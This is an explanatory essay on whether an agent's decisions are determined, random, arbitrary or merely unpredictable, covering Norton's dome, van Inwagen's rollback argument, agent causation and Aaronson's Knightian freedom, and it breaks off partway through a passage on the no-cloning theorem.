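# Whether an agent's decisions are fixed by its state and inputs, and what that means for predicting it

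## What it means for a decision to be determined, random or unpredictable

Determinism is the idea that earlier conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate everything that happens. The idea is ancient, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, there is still no agreement on whether it is true or what it would mean for human action. The dispute usually concerns people, but it applies to any agent, meaning anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. It also matters in practice to those who build or rely on artificial agents, because they would like to know beforehand what the agents will do. Saying that an agent's behaviour isn't fixed can mean that its decisions are undetermined, that they are random, or merely that no one can predict them. A very small agent is enough to show how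 these differ.

### Determined by what?

Consider a device that holds one digit, 0 or 1, in memory. When it receives a new digit, it outputs 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they match, then stores the new digit in place of the old one. Someone who knows only that a 1 has arrived cannot predict the output, because it also depends on the digit in memory.

The incoming digit is the device's input. The device's state is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. Here, that is only the stored digit, whereas a person's state would include memories, mood and much else. The transition rule takes a state and an input and gives an output and a new state.

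Now let K be some body of facts. K determines a decision if no two possible histories that agree on K differ in the decision. In symbols, with K(h) for the facts of that kind in a history h, and D(h) for the decision in it:

K(h₁) = K(h₂) implies D(h₁) = D(h₂), for all possible histories h₁ and h₂.

A history is possible if the transition rule allows it or, for the world at large, if the laws of nature allow it. K may contain only facts that hold before the decision, since otherwise a recording of the output would count as determining the decision.

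The device's current input and memory together determine its output, but the input alone does not. The last two inputs also determine it, because the memory always holds the previous input, so a person who has recorded the incoming digits can predict the output without inspecting the memory. If a set of facts K determines a decision, adding facts to K cannot change that, but removing facts can. The same output can therefore be determined relative to one set of facts and undetermined relative to a smaller one, so anyone who refers to "full knowledge" of an agent has to specify which facts that includes.

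A description of what determines a system's next step can easily omit how its parts are connected. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) joined two small machines, P and R, after specifying the behaviour of each completely. P's current state selects which of three rules R follows. When P is in state i and R is in state a, one way of connecting them sends R to state b, and another sends it to state c. The machines' rules and present states therefore don't determine what the pair does next unless we also specify how they are connected.

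An agent's surroundings matter in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright blue star has caught her eye. The complete state of the solar system one month earlier would not have fixed that decision, because the starlight had not yet arrived. If nothing travels faster than light, a description that did fix it would have to cover a sphere one light-month in radius.

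A system is deterministic when its complete state at one time, together with any outside input, fixes everything it does afterwards. Bishop, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, calls the core of this condition "unique evolution" and compares it to a film, which shows the same sequence of pictures every time it is started from the same frame.

### Random and arbitrary decisions

Where K does not determine a decision, it may still fix how likely each outcome is. The decision is then random relative to K. Put a radioactive atom in the device, and let the output be 1 if the atom decays within a time t and 0 if it does not. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Induction without Probabilities* (2007), gives the probability of decay as

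P(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ),

where τ is a time constant belonging to the element. Over one half-life, which is τ ln 2, this comes to exactly one half. On the orthodox reading of quantum mechanics no further fact about the atom would improve on that figure. Measurements of a particle's spin have the same character. A particle with a definite spin along one axis gives either result along a perpendicular axis with probability 0.5, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* cites Bell's theorem against the idea that each particle carries a hidden answer, at least if influences are local. The orthodox reading has rivals, though. Bishop points to pilot-wave theories, which agree with the experiments and are deterministic.

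Randomness relative to a smaller K is much more common and doesn't require exotic physics. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave an example in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). One of three urns contains only black balls, and the other two contain only white. Someone about to draw from urn C, without knowing which urn is which, gives black a probability of one third. If they learn that urn A contains white balls, they raise the probability to one half, and if they learn that B does too, they are certain of drawing black. The contents of urn C never change. Laplace wrote that probability is relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge. The figure of one third also depends on his rule that cases about which we are equally undecided count as equally possible, and a critic of the rule could reply that no figure follows from the facts alone.

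Philosophers also disagree about whether such a probability counts as chance when the full facts already settle the event. Emery notes in *Chance and Determinism* that this view is counterintuitive but that more and more philosophers accept it. The dispute matters much less once K is specified, because a larger body of facts can, without contradiction, settle what a smaller one makes only probable.

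A decision is arbitrary relative to K if K fixes neither the outcome nor a probability for it. The word is a label here and carries no suggestion of whim. Clear cases are hard to find, and one of the simplest comes from Newton's mechanics, of all places. Norton, in *The Dome*, describes a point mass at rest on top of a frictionless dome. The surface lies below the summit by h = (2/3g)r^(3/2), where r is the distance from the summit along the surface and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a unit mass, Newton's second law then becomes

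d²r/dt² = √r.

One solution is r = 0 for all time, in which the mass never moves. But for any time T there is another solution, in which the mass stays still until T and then, without any outside disturbance, slides away in some direction with r = (t − T)⁴/144. Differentiating that twice gives (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of r, so the equation holds. If the device outputs 1 if the mass moves within the first minute and 0 otherwise, the complete facts about the dome, the mass and the laws allow either output.

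Newton's laws also give no probability for when the mass will start to move. If every one-second interval were equally likely to contain the start of the motion, each would have probability zero, because there are infinitely many of them, and the mass would never move. The decay formula would work mathematically, but it needs a value for τ, and nothing about the dome provides one. On Norton's account, picking a value means inventing a physical property that the system lacks. Some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system, and nobody could make such a surface out of atoms. Norton answers that his argument only requires some such case to be conceivable, which is also all that a definition requires. It is much harder to say whether any real agent ever decides arbitrarily in this sense. People ordinarily face a milder condition that economists call Knightian uncertainty, where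 there is no agreed or reliable way to express the uncertainty as a single probability.

### Laplace's demon

In a famous passage of his book, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and that is vast enough "to submit these data to analysis". Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

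Determinism is the claim that the facts about the world at one instant fix its future. Predictability depends on whether a particular predictor can work out that future with the information, computing power and time it has. The philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism in terms of predictability, and many people still confuse the two, but Bishop holds that predictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a deterministic law.

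An undetermined decision can be easy to predict. Suppose the device outputs 1 unless an atom with a half-life of a billion years decays in the next second. On the orthodox reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines the output in advance, but a forecaster who always predicts 1 will almost never be wrong.

A system can also be determined but unpredictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an idealised billiard table that has a convex obstacle on it. Two shots that start in almost the same direction stay close together until they reach the obstacle. Each bounce off its curved side then widens the gap, and after several bounces the paths are unrelated. This is chaos, or sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Each exact starting point and direction still determines a single path, but the slightest measurement error soon makes a forecast useless. How random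 the motion looks also depends on how often and how precisely one records the ball's position. Noting every 30 seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in produces a highly random list, but noting every tenth of a second which two-centimetre square it is in does not.

### A machine with hidden gears

Unpredictability does not require chaos. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Mark Hadley describes a clockwork figure at a fairground. When a visitor inserts a coin, the figure pours a cup of tea and then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. It drinks if a lever inside a closed box is up, and does not if the lever is down. One cog moves the lever at every go, and a slower wheel moves it again at every seventh. An observer might work out the pattern in a few minutes with only those two, but ten cogs with ten positions each would give the box ten billion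 internal states.

Hadley's best variant has a cog so slow that it shifts the lever only once in 999,983 goes. If that were the only cog, a visitor who fed in a coin every ten seconds, day and night, could watch the figure drink for nearly four months and then see it refuse, although nothing about the coin, the tea or the fairground had changed. This would look like a change of mind, but an engineer with the box open could have predicted which coin the figure would refuse. In terms of K, the refusal is determined by the design, the cog's position and the coin together. The figure's past behaviour and the coin are not enough to determine it, because two such machines with their cogs in different positions can behave identically for a hundred thousand goes and differ on the next.

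Cutting a wheel to match a table of random numbers, with a tooth for each odd number and a gap for each even one, makes the disguise even better. The decisions are then settled before the first coin drops, but they have all the statistical marks of randomness. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a random process, which works by chance, from a random product, which is a sequence without a pattern. *Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle 2005) instead uses "randomness" for a kind of unpredictability, and in that sense the tea-drinker may well be random for the people in front of the stall. Defining randomness by what K fixes keeps the machine's state separate from its audience's.

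Hadley goes further and claims that no conceivable test could distinguish a deterministic agent's decisions from an indeterministic one's. This seems right for the outputs of a single sealed machine, since one can always build a deterministic machine afterwards that reproduces any finite record. The claim is less convincing when one can run the agent again from exactly the same state and inputs. If two such runs produced different outputs, that would show that state and inputs do not determine the output. Matching outputs would prove less, though a long series of them would make it hard to believe that each output was a fifty-fifty chance. The difficulty is making the state and inputs exactly the same, and nobody can come close to that with a person.

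### Free will

Most philosophical interest in determinism comes from a worry that Bishop summarises as the consequence argument. If determinism is true, a person's acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither of those is up to the person, so the acts are not either.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if every decision is determined. Compatibilists look for freedom in the way a decision comes about. Hadley, a compatibilist, describes a deterministic agent that signs its name with its right hand until someone challenges it to do otherwise, and then uses its left. He argues that this agent can do otherwise in the everyday sense.

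Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that free will exists and requires some decisions to be undetermined. Its defenders disagree about what else free will requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* distinguishes theories in which free acts need no cause, those in which earlier events cause them without making them inevitable, and those in which the agent causes them.

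Sceptics think that nobody has free will. Hard determinists conclude this from determinism, as in Lander University's textbook *Reading for Philosophical Inquiry*. Other sceptics add that indeterminism would not give us free will either, because if a thief could have decided not to steal with everything up to that moment the same, then whether the thief steals looks like luck.

### Ways to escape prediction

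Someone who only wants to forecast an agent does not need to settle that dispute, and will find it more useful to know why forecasts fail. Besides hidden facts, chance and missing probabilities, there are two other reasons. First, the calculation may take too long, even for a predictor that has all the facts and knows the rule, and for some questions about programs, called undecidable, no general method of calculation exists. Second, the agent may learn of the forecast and change what it does. The extreme case is a contrapredictive agent, which is built to do the opposite of any prediction of its action that it learns.

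| Why the prediction fails | Do the full state, the inputs and the rule determine the decision? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden facts | Yes | Hadley's tea-drinker, seen with the box closed |
| Chance | No, but they fix a probability | A device that outputs 1 if an atom decays within one half-life |
| No probability | No, and they fix no probability | A device that outputs 1 if the mass on Norton's dome moves within a minute |
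| No time to compute | Yes | A program that runs a billion steps with no known shortcut, against a predictor with a slower computer |
| A prediction that changes the outcome | Yes, once the prediction counts among the inputs | A device that reads the announced forecast and outputs the other digit |

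## The argument that every decision is either determined or random

Some sceptics about free will think it makes no difference whether determinism is true, because free will would be impossible either way. Their argument is short:

1. Either earlier events determine a decision or they do not.
2. If earlier events determine it, it is not free.
3. If they do not determine it, it is random.
4. If it is random, it is not free.
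5. Therefore no decision is free.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The first premise is true as long as "earlier events" means the same thing in both halves. If it means the complete state of the world just before the decision, for example, that state either determines the decision or does not. Compatibilists reject the second premise, which philosophers usually support with the consequence argument. Some libertarians reject the fourth because they think a decision can involve chance and still be the agent's own.

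The third premise often goes unnoticed, but it does not follow from anything before it. It leaves out arbitrary decisions, for which K fixes neither the choice nor its probability, so it needs a further argument that no decisions are arbitrary.

A sceptic could instead use "random" loosely, to mean only "undetermined". The third premise is then true by definition, but the fourth loses its support. People find the fourth plausible because they think of dice and coins, and an undetermined decision might not be like those. People who say that something happened by chance may mean that nobody could have predicted it, that nothing determined it, that nobody intended it, or that nobody controlled it. Only the last obviously threatens freedom, and showing that nothing determined a decision does not show that nobody controlled it.

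### Machines with several permitted moves

In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the computer scientist Aaronson calls the step from "not determined" to "random" a glaring fallacy. His counterexample is the nondeterministic machine, a theoretical computer whose rule lists the permitted next moves for each state and input. Unlike a probabilistic machine's rule, it doesn't assign probabilities to those moves.

Suppose a lock opens for only one string of 20 binary digits, and a machine picks the digits one at a time. If it tosses a fair coin for each digit, its probability of opening the lock is 1 in 1,048,576. For a nondeterministic machine, exactly one sequence of permitted moves opens the lock, but the probability that the machine follows that sequence is undefined.

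Computer scientists use this difference to define two classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in NP if a nondeterministic machine has at least one permitted route to "yes" in a reasonable number of steps whenever the answer is yes, and no such route when the answer is no. A problem is in BPP if a machine that tosses coins can get the right answer in a reasonable number of steps with a probability of at least two thirds. Aaronson points out that there could be no such class as NP if every undetermined move had to be random.

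A nondeterministic machine is a mathematical device for describing what is possible. Nobody has built one, and a real computer has to try the moves in some order or choose among them at random. The example shows that the idea of several permitted outcomes without probabilities is coherent, which is all Aaronson uses it for. A student at the lecture objected that physics does not allow this, because classical physics is deterministic and quantum mechanics always gives probabilities. Aaronson answered that quantum mechanics gives them only after one specifies both the state of a system and the measurement. The state belongs to K whether or not anyone knows it, so this answer depends on the measurement, which the experimenter may not have chosen yet.

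In a 2013 essay, Aaronson makes the same distinction with two software bugs. One program fails when its random-number generator returns 3456, and the other fails when the user types 3456. If the generator picks evenly from the 10,000 numbers from 0000 to 9999, the first program fails about once in 10,000 runs, and its programmer may decide to accept that. The programmer can't calculate a comparable rate for the second program, because users might never type 3456, or a customer whose door code is 3456 might type it every morning. A careful programmer therefore has to make the program work for any number the user might enter.

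The user's typing is a good example of uncertainty that a programmer can't express as a probability. It is a less convincing example of an arbitrary event, because the state of the user's brain and surroundings may determine every keystroke. Aaronson has also suggested that quantum states he calls freebits are a physical source of uncertainty that no measurement could remove, but the point about the bugs does not depend on this.

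### What the dome proves

Norton's dome is a better example of arbitrariness, because Newton's laws allow the mass at its summit to start sliding at any time or never, and give no probability for when it will. Critics object that this is an artefact of an idealised shape. A standard theorem about differential equations guarantees a single solution for each starting position and velocity, but only if the force does not vary too steeply with position. On the dome, the force on a unit mass at a distance r from the summit is √r, and its slope, 1/(2√r), grows without limit towards the summit, where the surface's curvature is infinite. Rounding off the summit even slightly makes the force near it proportional to r, so a mass that starts at rest on the summit never moves. The dome therefore refutes the general claim that a law must either determine an outcome or give it a probability, but it is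 no evidence that anything in a brain or a computer behaves this way.

Arbitrariness isn't enough for freedom either, since the mass on the dome has no control over when it slides. A sceptic can therefore repair the argument by saying that an undetermined decision is either random or arbitrary, and that neither kind is free. But the sceptic then needs a separate reason to think that arbitrary decisions aren't free, because the comparison with coins doesn't apply to them. In 2000, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen instead used his rollback argument to try to show that any undetermined choice would be random.

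### Replaying Alice's choice

In van Inwagen's story, Alice must choose between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth. Suppose her choice was free and nothing determined it. God then returns the universe to exactly its state one minute earlier and lets events run forward again. He does this a thousand times.

Because nothing determines the choice, Alice lies in some replays and tells the truth in others. Van Inwagen expected the proportions to converge. In a passage quoted in Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, a page on a teaching website, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after 100 replays, and told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after 1,000, counting the original choice. The split need not be even. In Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance*, Alice lies 35 times in 100 replays, 326 times in 1,000 and 3,076 times in 10,000, which suggests that the share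 of lies is approaching 0.3.

Van Inwagen thought that someone who had watched 726 replays would have the "inescapable impression" that whatever Alice does in the next one will be due to chance. The 727th replay starts from the same state as the original events and all the other replays, so if its outcome is due to chance, theirs are too. The original choice also could not depend on whether God replays it afterwards. Van Inwagen concluded that Alice's actual choice was a mere matter of chance.

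Buchak breaks the argument into three premises:

- **P1.** If Alice's choice is undetermined, then the more often God replays it, the more likely it is that the ratio of lies to truths will converge to a definite number.
- **P2.** If the ratio would converge, then before Alice chooses, lying and telling the truth each have a definite objective probability, equal to their share of the replays.
- **P3.** If an act has a definite objective probability at a time, it cannot be a free act at that time.

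P1 and P2 together would justify the step from "undetermined" to "random", and P3 would justify the step from "random" to "not free".

The philosopher Christopher Franklin rejects the story because the same world cannot have several different futures. Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, answer that God does not need to turn back time. He could wait until Alice has chosen, delete her memory of it and put every particle back where it was. Franklin also objects that libertarians have always believed that different replays would have different results. That is true, but van Inwagen's observer can also forecast what share of the results will be lies, and chance would explain why such a forecast works.

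### Does the ratio have to settle?

Buchak thinks that van Inwagen's confidence in P1 comes from the law of large numbers. Let Sₙ be the number of lies in n independent replays, and suppose that Alice lies with the same probability p in each. Then, for any margin ε > 0, however small,

P(|Sₙ/n − p| > ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

The share of lies is therefore more and more likely to be close to p. But the law applies only if p exists. We assume it does for a coin, but for Alice that is what P1 and P2 are supposed to prove, so the argument is circular.

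Van Inwagen's story does not rule out a different sequence, in which Alice lies once, then tells the truth 9 times, then lies 90 times, then tells the truth 900 times, and so on.

| Replays so far | Latest block | Lies so far | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 lie | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 9 truths | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 lies | 91 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 truths | 91 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 lies | 9,091 | 90.9% |
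| 100,000 | 90,000 truths | 9,091 | 9.1% |

The share keeps swinging between roughly 1/11 and 10/11 forever. Such a sequence would be extremely unlikely if Alice lied with a fixed probability of 0.3 each time, but without some such probability there is no basis for calling it unlikely. Its orderliness looks suspicious, because every replay starts from the same state and Alice cannot know how many came before, but the share can fail to settle without it. For example, one could shuffle the choices made between the 11th replay and the 1,000th, or use a messier pattern.

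Even someone who could watch the replays could not test P1, because the share in which the agent lies, measured over any finite number of replays, could turn out very different over ten times as many.

Pruss (2022) argues that even if the ratio did settle, that would not count against Alice's control. If Alice did the same thing every time, he thinks, that would be evidence against her control, and a ratio that never settled would be either neutral or evidence against it. But not every possible result can count against a hypothesis, so a ratio that settled must be neutral or count in favour of her control. A commenter on Pruss's blog questioned whether identical results would be evidence against control, since an agent might be able to lie and still tell the truth every time. If they need not be, the comparison no longer supports Pruss's conclusion.

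### Choices without probabilities

Buchak's criticism leaves room for what she calls chance-incompatibilism, the view that an act cannot be free if it had a definite chance of occurring beforehand. Someone who holds this view can still believe in free will by denying that free acts have such chances.

This seems to conflict with quantum mechanics, but Buchak borrows an answer from the philosopher Alan Hájek. The Born rule, which supplies the probabilities in quantum mechanics, gives the probability of a result on condition that someone makes a particular measurement, but not the probability that they will make it. If making a measurement is a free act, the theory does not assign that act an unconditional probability.

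Conditional probabilities could still cause trouble. Let A be Alice's lie and C some other physical event. By the rules of probability,

P(A) = P(A | C) P(C) + P(A | not C) P(not C).

If physics fixed P(C) and both conditional probabilities, it would also fix P(A). So if A has no probability but C does, at least one of the conditional probabilities must be missing. Buchak concedes that this may be hard to defend for anyone who thinks decisions have ordinary descriptions at the level of particles, because physics gives conditional probabilities for such events. A libertarian who rejects P1 therefore has a consistent position, but has to explain why the probabilities in physics don't extend to decisions.

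### How reasons influence a choice

It would be odd if Alice's reasons for telling the truth made her no more likely to tell it. Schlosser develops this thought into an argument in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*. He accepts Buchak's criticism of P1 but thinks libertarians are committed to probabilities anyway. Most of them agree that a free agent must be capable of acting rationally. In such an agent, the reasons that seem stronger must tend to have more influence. Suppose Alice thinks the case for honesty is much stronger than the case for lying. If her choice is undetermined, her reasons can't settle it in advance, but they can incline her towards honesty. Schlosser can make sense of this only if they raise the probability that she tells the truth. In that case, her telling the truth must have a probability before she chooses.

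The same holds when Alice acts against her better judgement. If she thinks she ought to lie but tells the truth because of her upbringing, both the judgement and the upbringing influenced her before she acted.

Schlosser allows the probability that Alice tells the truth to be inexact. It might be only "about 0.8", or only somewhat higher than the probability that she lies. Strictly speaking, the choice would then still be arbitrary, because it has no definite probability. But he thinks this makes no difference to her freedom, and he restates P1 and P3 without the word "definite". If a 0.7 chance of telling the truth would make it mere luck that she did, a chance of roughly 0.7 would hardly make it less a matter of luck.

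A defender of choices without probabilities might reply that reasons work by excluding options. Alice's reasons might exclude every cruel lie but leave a kind lie and the truth both open, much as the state of a nondeterministic machine restricts its permitted moves. Her reasons would then influence her choice without giving the remaining options probabilities. However, exclusion is all or nothing, whereas reasons seem to come in degrees, and Schlosser wants those degrees explained. He grants that influence does not strictly entail probability, and his case rests partly on being unable to think of any other account, though nobody seems to have a good one.

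### The luck objection

Suppose, then, that Alice's choice does have a probability. According to P3, this rules out freedom, and the usual reason for believing it is the luck objection. If Alice tells the truth and then lies in a replay, everything before the choice was the same in both cases, including her character, her reasons and how carefully she weighed them. Nothing about her before the choice explains the difference, so it looks like luck. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, compares undetermined actions with openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would count as exercises of free will, and argues that libertarians have no plausible way to tell the two apart.

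The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane replies that there is more than one kind of control. Nobody can guarantee beforehand how an undetermined choice will turn out, but Alice may still be able to do whichever of the two things she most wants to do, when she wants to, on purpose, for her own reasons and without coercion. If she tells the truth, it is because she wants to be honest, and if she lies, it is to spare someone's feelings.

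Kane's theory is event-causal, which means that an agent controls an action if the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. Bernáth and Tőzsér compare the moment of choice on such a theory to a tiny die in the brain that the agent's own desires, beliefs and character have set rolling. Event-causal libertarians can accept the comparison. Critics such as Schlosser agree that Alice has some control in this case, because her reasons cause what she does, but they think she lacks the power to select one option over the other, since which want she acts on depends on how the die lands.

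### Agent causation

Agent-causal libertarians try to supply that missing power. They regard an agent as a lasting thing, which philosophers call a substance, that can cause a decision directly. On an event-causal theory, "Alice caused her decision" is short for saying that her beliefs and desires caused it. Agent-causal libertarians hold that Alice herself is also a cause, in addition to her beliefs, desires and any other events. In their view, earlier events leave two outcomes open, and she settles which one happens.

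The philosopher Timothy O'Connor combines this view with probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that he will decide to join his students at the pub. O'Connor says he can resist this inclination just as well as act on it. We can use the probability to predict how often he would go if the same situation came up many times, but each time the decision is up to him.

Van Inwagen thought that agent causation did not help. In a later version of his story, God replays a decision by a woman called Marie, who exercises her agent-causal power in 30% of the replays. Whether she exercises that power looks like a matter of chance, just as the choice itself did in the earlier version.

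Bernáth and Tőzsér object instead that O'Connor's two explanations compete. If Alice settles what happens in each replay, she also settles the whole sequence, such as truth, lie, truth, and therefore the share of lies in it. That leaves nothing for the probability to explain. Probability can explain the share of heads in a series of coin tosses, but only because chance selects the sequence. Two tosses of a fair coin can give heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads or tails-tails, all equally likely. Two of the four contain one head and one tail, so an even split is twice as likely as two heads. If someone laid the coins down by hand, counting the possible sequences would not help us predict the split.

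Perhaps the probabilities instead influence how Alice uses her power on each occasion. Suppose she has a 51% probability of telling the truth and a 49% probability of lying. Bernáth and Tőzsér argue that we should then expect either the truth every time or nothing in particular, rather than the truth 51% of the time. This is less convincing, because a person can think the truth slightly more likely in each replay without expecting it a thousand times in a row. They would have to answer that such a person is treating the choices as chance events, which they are not on an agent-causal theory, and that returns the dispute to its starting point. They also consider a law of nature that would correct the proportion of truths by making Alice lie 500 times after she had told the truth 500 times, but they think its metaphysics is absurd.

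They conclude that a libertarian who wants agents to have this direct power over both outcomes should deny that free choices have objective probabilities. Buchak left this option open, and a libertarian who takes it must answer Schlosser by explaining how reasons can influence a choice without making it more probable. *A New Role for Rollbacks* also finds a gap in the reasoning, because even if probabilities would explain nothing about free choices, it doesn't follow that the two could not coexist.

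The philosopher Derk Pereboom makes a weaker claim. Suppose the physical facts give Alice a 0.3 probability of lying, but she is free to choose either way each time. Pereboom argues that it would be an incredible coincidence if she lied in 30% of a long run of replays. An agent-causal libertarian can reply that the agent's power might follow the physical probabilities, in which case the match is no coincidence. Pereboom thinks such a power would be too similar to ordinary causation by events to solve the problem of luck.

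*A New Role for Rollbacks* also defends P3 against Kane. If Alice lies with a probability of 0.3 in each of 10,000 independent replays, the chance that the share of lies falls outside 28% to 32% is less than 1 in 50,000. She seems able to do otherwise in any single replay, but not able to produce a very different share. By contrast, someone who freely chooses the colour of every pixel in a picture could have made each pixel a different colour, and so could have made a completely different picture. If we learned that they could not have made a different picture, we would doubt that the individual pixels were up to them. The paper's principle is that the ability to do otherwise, in the sense that free will requires, must carry over from single acts to whatever those acts add up to.

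The paper acknowledges that not every property carries over in this way. Each atom in a radioactive lump has an even chance of decaying within one half-life, but it's practically certain that about half the lump will decay. The principle is meant only for the kind of ability that makes an agent free, and it is plausible for the pixels. Applying it to Alice is a problem, because it means inferring that she cannot do something from the fact that she almost certainly will not. A painter who loathes orange will almost certainly never paint an all-orange picture, but nothing prevents it. Anyone who thinks Alice is like the painter can accept the arithmetic and still reject P3.

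Schlosser regards agent causation as a credible answer to the luck objection, but one that requires a large assumption. We can see why being moved by one's own reasons is a form of control. Agent-causal theorists add a further power and assert that using it is also control, although many kinds of causing are not. They say that the agent settles the choice but don't explain how.

### An agent that uses chance

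Projective simulation, a design for learning agents from artificial intelligence research, shows one way chance might contribute to a decision. The agent's memory is a network of clips, which are short fragments of past experience. A perception excites one clip, and the excitation jumps at random from clip to clip until it reaches one linked strongly enough to an action, which the agent then takes. If the action is rewarded, every jump that led to it becomes more likely in future. The agent also creates new clips by randomly varying old ones, so it can try out episodes that never happened.

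Suppose that the sight of a fork in a path excites clip A with a probability of 0.6 and clip B with a probability of 0.4. A leads to a left turn with a probability of 0.9, and B does with a probability of 0.2. The probability that the agent turns left is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Replays from exactly this memory and input would produce left turns about 62% of the time, so van Inwagen's argument seems to apply. Defenders of the model admit that one can calculate such a figure in simple cases, but they think it leaves out the agent. They say the agent gets from the fork to the turn by a series of small steps, not one random leap, and that the probabilities of those steps reflect what it has done before and what resulted. They add that a real agent is open to its surroundings, so a cosmic ray might strike it in one replay and not in another. That point does little against van Inwagen,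 because in his thought experiment God resets the entire universe, and a ray that still strikes in only some replays does so by chance.

The noise is useful. A random association can get the agent out of a line of thought that leads nowhere, and the invented clips give it options that were not in its past experience. Animals benefit from randomness more simply, by fleeing in directions a predator cannot anticipate.

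Control is harder to find in the noise. Learning shapes the odds, and if left turns keep earning rewards, the agent will end up turning left nearly every time. But while the probability of a left turn is 0.62, nothing about the agent settles whether it turns left on this occasion. Chance settles that in several steps instead of one, but the extra steps give the agent no more control, just as extra rounds in a lottery give a ticket holder no more say in who wins. Since the agent's choices have probabilities, those who consider it free have to reject P3, as Kane does.

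The model's defenders also accept that the agent would behave much the same in most situations with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. They regard such a generator as incidental to the design, but simulations on ordinary computers already rely on one. Unlike Alice, such an agent can actually be replayed. If someone restores its memory, its input and the generator's starting value, it will take the same route through its clips every time. If this version controls its turns as well as an undetermined one would, the control comes from the memory and the learning, and a compatibilist can accept all of it.

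## Uncertainty that no probability describes

Libertarians who deny that free choices have probabilities need to explain how such choices could arise in a brain made of ordinary matter. In his 2013 essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson considers how physics might allow them. He asks whether people have what he calls Knightian freedom, rather than free will itself, because whatever scientists found, a sceptic could still deny that a decision was really the agent's own. A system has Knightian freedom if no physically possible observer can learn to predict it, even probabilistically, without destroying it. Aaronson calls any other system mechanistic.

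Knightian uncertainty is named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. Aaronson illustrates it with a contrast. Nearly everyone would give a probability of one half that the last digit of the Dow Jones stock index will be even three weeks from now. But reasonable people disagree widely about whether humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years, and they have no agreed way of settling the matter. Better theories might remove much of this uncertainty, so Aaronson looks for a kind that no technology permitted by the laws of physics could remove.

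### A contest with a predictor

Aaronson makes the definition precise by imagining a contest. A predictor observes a person for as long as it needs and receives a copy of the signals that reach the person's brain from the eyes, ears and blood. It may interview the person, scan their brain or send in tiny robots to map the neurons, but it may not kill the person to make them predictable. It must then produce a rule that gives a probability for everything the person might do, given any future inputs.

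Let D be the probabilities that someone could calculate from the exact physical state of the person and their surroundings, and let E be the predictor's probabilities. The distance between them is

½ Σ |D(b) − E(b)|,

where the sum runs over all possible behaviours b. If D gives tea 0.8 and coffee 0.2, and E gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the distance is 0.05. People are mechanistic if, for any ε and δ above zero, some predictor can bring this distance below ε after a finite time, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over whatever chance inputs come along. If no predictor can do that, people are free.

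The definition assumes that D exists. A decision that is free in Aaronson's sense can therefore be random relative to the complete state of the world. It is arbitrary only relative to a smaller K, the facts that an observer could gather while leaving the person intact. This is too weak for Buchak's chance-incompatibilist, who denies that free choices have any objective probability. Aaronson also admits that the definition sets no time limit, so a predictor that needed 10¹⁰⁰ years of observation would still count as successful.

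Radioactive atoms are mechanistic by this test, because physicists can measure their half-lives as precisely as they like. A robot that uses radioactive decay to make its decisions is mechanistic too, so known quantum randomness doesn't make a system free. For a system to be free, something must prevent the predictor from learning the state it would need to calculate the probabilities.

### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

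Nothing in classical physics does this, because in principle one can measure a classical system as finely as one likes without disturbing it. In quantum mechanics there is an obstacle, the no-cloning theorem. The simplest quantum system is the qubit, whose state is

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩,

where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are two basic states and α and β are numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Someone who measures the qubit gets 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The measurement yields that one digit and wipes out everything else about α and β.

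With many copies of the qubit, one could measure each of them and estimate α and β from the results. So suppose there were a copying machine that took in any qubit together with a blank one in the state |0⟩ and returned two qubits in the original state. Given the basic states, it would turn |0⟩|0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, which means that a machine's effect on a sum of states is the sum of its effects on each. The machine must therefore turn (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|0⟩ into

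α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

But two genuine copies would be in the state (α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩), which is

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

These are the same only if αβ = 0, so the machine works for the two basic states and fails for every superposition of them. With α = β = 1/√2, for example, measurements of the machine's two output qubits would always agree, whereas measurements of two real copies would disagree half the time.

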